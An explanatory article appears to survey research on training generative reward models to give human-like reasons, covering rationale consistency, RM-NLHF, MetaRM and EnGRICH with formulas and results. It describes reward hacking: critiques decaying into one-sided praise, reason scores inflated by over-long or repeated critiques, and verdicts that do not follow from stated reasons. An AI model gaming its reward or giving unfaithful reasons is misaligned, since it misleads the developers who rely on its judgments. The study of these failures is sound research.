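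It is not clear that either score measures faithfulness here. The model originally got these examples wrong, and the researchers then had it write new explanations for the correct answers, so these explanations can't describe why it gave its original answers. The checks mainly show how strongly an explanation's text can influence the model's answer, which it can do even without giving a good reason.

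## Rewarding models for their reasons as well as their labels

Training can also reward a model when the reasons it writes match the ones people gave. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for reward models, which judge the responses of other language models. The human label in this case records which of two responses to the same request a person preferred. Developers then use the reward model's judgments in place of people's to train chatbots, so its mistakes can affect how the chatbots behave.

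Older reward models score each response without explanation. A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses before labeling one as better, so a reader might expect the critique to show why the model prefers that response.

### How a lucky guess earns a reward

Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning on its verdicts alone. For each pair of responses, the model writes several critiques, each followed by a verdict. The verdict earns 1 if it matches the human preference and 0 if it does not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward R_i with the others for the same pair:

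A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If A_i is positive, training makes every token of output i more probable, including those in the critique. Suppose six of eight verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is 0.58 for each right verdict and −1.73 for each wrong one. If two of the right verdicts follow worthless critiques, training reinforces those critiques as strongly as the sound ones.

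This happens often when only two verdicts are possible. Suppose a model finds sound reasons, and therefore the right verdict, for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so 80% of its verdicts are right, a quarter of them by luck. If each question had a thousand equally likely answers, as a mathematics problem might, fewer than one in a thousand right answers would be lucky. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones, but they cannot rewrite a choice between two responses as an open question.

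*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give a flawed critique for a correct preference. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compare responses and explain their preferences. A critique counted as flawed if its main arguments had little overlap with the annotators'. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct preferences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 44%. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model.

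In one example, a model correctly chose the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. According to its rationale, both answers were factually correct and the first was better structured, but the human critique had found historical errors in the second.

The contrast with mathematics may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers checked mathematical solutions for validity, but they checked critiques for similarity to what an annotator wrote, and a sound critique can make different points from the annotator's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the similarity, including for its own critiques.

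### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a more detailed measure of reason agreement, called rationale consistency. Their procedure, MetaJudge, has five steps:

1. A language model splits the annotators' comments on a pair of responses into atomic reasons, each of which makes one specific point. It drops vague remarks and merges duplicates.
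2. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. When the researchers compare models, every model lists the same number of reasons, for example five.
3. Another language model scores how well each of the reward model's reasons matches a human one, from 0 to 1. A complaint that does not locate the problem gets 0.
4. The procedure pairs each human reason with at most one of the model's reasons, and each of the model's with at most one human reason, so that the total score S is as high as possible.
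5. It divides S by the number of human reasons, n, and averages the result over all N pairs of responses.

In symbols, with s_ij for the score of human reason i against model reason j, and π for a one-to-one matching:

S = max_π Σ_((i,j)∈π) s_ij

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ_k S_k / n_k

The one-to-one rule stops a broad reason, such as "A ignores the instructions", from counting several times. The measure is the share of human reasons recovered, so a bad extra reason carries no penalty beyond taking up a place on the model's list.

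The researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons covering general conversation, programming, science and several languages. Each comparison has three to seven human reasons, averaging 4.4.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. The annotators preferred response B and gave four reasons:

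- A leaves out the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B, which matched the human label. o3-mini's stated reasons were that B labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and separated the versions clearly. It missed all of the four reasons, including that A was too long. o3 noted that A broke the limit and omitted the name, and that B omitted the words "play in advance". It missed only the hashtags, so its consistency was 0.75, compared with 0 for o3-mini.

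Among the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy generally had higher consistency, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower consistency. The best models reached a consistency of about 0.4. All 19 are older than today's leading models.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a model gives the right verdict but the wrong reasons. AI safety researchers normally use it for a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The experiments do not test for such a strategy, and a model that has learned to rely on emoji and layout can produce the same pattern without intending to deceive anyone.

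### How reasons degrade under label-only training

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a new domain of 207 creative-writing comparisons judged by different annotators. The model's reward for correct verdicts rose almost exactly as it did when the researchers also rewarded reasons, so measuring label agreement alone would not have revealed the decline.

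The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 tag the flaws in each reason to see what had changed. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% to 62% of reasons. Remarks about style alone and claims that nobody could check also became more common. The researchers suggest that the model stopped checking carefully because doing so had little effect on the reward, and that it often chose a winner first and then praised that response. The second suggestion is harder to establish, because a model could compare two responses carefully and still report only the winner's strengths.

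The benchmark may exaggerate the decline because its instructions for splitting the annotators' comments keep only problems. A model that writes "B names the product" instead of "A omits the product's name" may therefore lose credit for the same observation.

This seems to have happened in a comparison of two move lists for a video-game character. The annotators criticized response B for leaving out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the model's reason was that A had this section, and it received credit. After label-only training, its reason was that A included all the required sections, and it received no credit. Wording cannot explain the whole decline, because consistency fell further on creative writing, where the reasons include strengths as well as problems.

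*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with another kind of reward model, which lists criteria and states which response is better on each before giving an overall verdict. Label-only training raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9%, but a measure of how well its criteria matched people's fell from 30.2 to 27.4. On the criteria that matched, the share of correct judgments fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. These tests follow Wang, Liu and colleagues' method and also use HelpSteer3, so they are not a fully independent confirmation.

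### Multiplying the two rewards

The remedy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is to multiply a score for the reasons by the score for the verdict:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is the average precision of the list of reasons:

R_rationale = Σ_k P@k · 1(k) / n

Here 1(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and P@k is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose humans gave four reasons and the model recovers three. If it lists these three first, the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. If it lists two irrelevant reasons before them, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. The reward is therefore higher when the model puts the important reasons first.

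The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, with and without the reason score, and compared their verdicts on two other benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and avoids being swayed by attractive style. JudgeBench uses responses that can be verified as correct or incorrect, which makes stylistic cues less useful there too.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
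|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains were 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 points on JudgeBench. Surface cues help less on these tests, so the gains are some evidence that rewarding reasons reduces reliance on shortcuts.

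The reasons themselves improved much less outside the training domain. Compared with the model before training, **consistency rose by 12 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 points on creative writing**, from 0.239 to 0.253. Consistency on creative writing was 8.5 points higher than after label-only training, mostly because label-only training reduced it. Part of the gap between the two domains may exist because the model learned to match lists of problems, while the creative-writing lists also contain strengths.

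The researchers also used the 30-billion-parameter reward models to train a chatbot. On a benchmark of creative-writing requests, the chatbot scored 69.1% with a reward model that had learned from reasons and 62.0% with one that had not. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

When only the reasons were rewarded, the model learned to produce verdicts inconsistent with them, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict prevents this during training, since even a perfect list of reasons earns nothing when the verdict is wrong.

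### Adding the rewards

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which calls its method RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for good reasons instead. A wrong verdict earns 0, an output in the wrong format earns −1, and a right verdict earns

R = 1 + λ · R_process

R_process is 1 if the F1 overlap between the critique's main arguments and the human ones is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the size of the bonus. The table applies three rewards to the advertising example, with λ = 0.5. It assumes that all the reasons count as main arguments and that o3 listed only its three matching ones. The last row is invented.

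| Output | Verdict only | Product | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini: right verdict, no matching reasons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| o3: right verdict, three matching reasons | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Wrong verdict, three matching reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the product, o3-mini's output receives no more reward than a wrong verdict. If none of the sampled critiques contains a matching reason, they all receive 0 and the model learns nothing from that pair. With the sum, the model can learn to prefer the right verdict even then, but a correct guess without a matching reason still receives most of the reward.

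Neither method gives credit for reasons when the verdict is wrong. When the RM-NLHF researchers removed this restriction from a 7-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Without any reward for reasons, it was 61.6%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores average 63.4%.)

#### Predicting the reward with MetaRM

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 examples in the main RM-NLHF training set had them. Using the bonus only where critiques were available gave worse results than leaving it out, perhaps because outputs of equal quality then earned different rewards on different examples.

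The researchers therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus from the request, both responses and the generated critique. They trained it to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the reward calculated from human critiques. They used its prediction as the bonus for examples without a human critique.

MetaRM is also subject to distribution shift, because it first learns from critiques written by the untrained reward model, whose critiques change as training proceeds. When the researchers froze MetaRM, its scores gradually became less accurate. They therefore update it at every training step on new critiques of examples that also have human critiques, and only then use it to score critiques of the other examples.

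In a smaller experiment, half of the examples kept their human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Reward for the other half | 7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict plus frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict plus updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Updating MetaRM helped by less than a point over keeping it frozen, and updating it too aggressively lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 54.1%. Continual updates also correct only for changes in the critiques. All the human critiques come from HelpSteer3, so MetaRM cannot learn from them what people would say about a very different kind of request, or what annotators with other preferences would say.

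#### Gaming the reason score

Training also sometimes raised the reason score without improving the reasons. When RM-NLHF measured only the share of human arguments recovered, the reward model wrote far too many arguments. Using F1, which penalizes extra arguments, solved this at first. Later in training, the model began to repeat the same critique, and its reason score rose while its verdicts got worse. RM-NLHF then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

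### A less favourable comparison

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with both methods as baselines for their own. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency (product) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither earlier method had a clear advantage over label-only training. The comparison is unfair to the product reward, which needs human critiques and so could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples. RM-NLHF used all of them, so its result is stronger evidence, but the researchers who tested it had a competing method and may not have found the best settings for RM-NLHF.

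EnGRICH learns from human critiques which points a good critique of each pair should cover. It then checks whether the model's critique covers each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. When all the sampled verdicts are wrong, the model also receives this feedback and tries again. Removing the reward for good critiques lowered the Gemma model's average accuracy by about two points. The share of its correct verdicts that had unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Rewarding reasons can therefore help, but how much it helps depends heavily on how the reward works.

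### Do matching reasons explain the verdict?

Rationale consistency measures whether a model's stated reasons match those humans give, but not whether they are faithful, meaning that they determined the model's verdict. A reward model whose rationale cites the excessive length of A's advertisements receives the same reward whether the length or the layout determined its verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, the RM-NLHF researchers and Chen and colleagues do not report changing the responses or the critique to see whether the verdict changes accordingly. This test matters because, in the failed attempt to reward reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that did not follow from its reasons. Rewarding both reasons and verdicts discourages such conflicts, but does not require the verdict to depend on the reasons.

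*Judging the Justification* (2026) takes judgments that reach the same correct verdict and ranks them by the quality of their justification. This separates well-justified verdicts from lucky guesses, but even a good justification may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

#### Valid reasons that nobody listed

A model gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotators left out. In the video-game example, the label-only model's rationale correctly pointed out that response B misspelled the character's name. This error was not among the annotators' three reasons, so it did not count. Training on such lists could make a model less likely to report problems that people overlook.

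It is also unclear how high consistency could go, because Wang, Liu and colleagues do not report how many of one annotator's reasons another annotator would recover. People who agree on a label often give different reasons, so the best models' 0.4 may be closer to human performance than it looks.

Chen and colleagues' method can reward unlisted reasons. A separate model, called a probe, receives the two responses and one of the reward model's criteria, but not the overall verdict. Training rewards the reward model when its judgment on that criterion matches the probe's, whether they favor the same response or both call a tie. After training with this reward and guidance on choosing criteria, 65.8% of judgments on matched criteria were correct, compared with 54.3% after training on labels alone. But the probe learned from a larger language model's judgments, so the reward measures agreement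 with a model rather than directly with people.

#### How reliable the matching is

Language models also do the matching, and their errors could affect both the scores and the training. Wang, Liu and colleagues offer three checks in reply:

- They inspected 93 of the lists of human reasons and found that these faithfully reflected the original comments.
- They compared two matching models, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, whose consistency scores for the tested models were almost the same (R² = 0.983).
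- They compared the ranking of models on HelpSteer3 with the ranking on creative writing, and found a correlation of 0.85.

These checks support using the measure to rank models. They are weaker evidence that individual matches are right, since two language models can make the same mistakes. The inspection of 93 cases covered only how human comments were split, and the researchers report no human check of the matches.

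The RM-NLHF researchers tested their scoring on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini, the model they used in training, agreed with 86% of these labels when it compared main arguments with a human critique, but with only 49% when it judged the critiques directly. Human reasons therefore made the scoring much more accurate, although with 49 examples the true figure for the first method could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

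Another risk is that a reward model learns to give reasons that one particular matching model scores highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular if the final judge belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the training reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoided this by using a Qwen model for matching in training and DeepSeek-R1 to measure consistency afterward. Chen and colleagues used Qwen models for both, so part of the improvement in their model's reasons could reflect preferences that Qwen models share.
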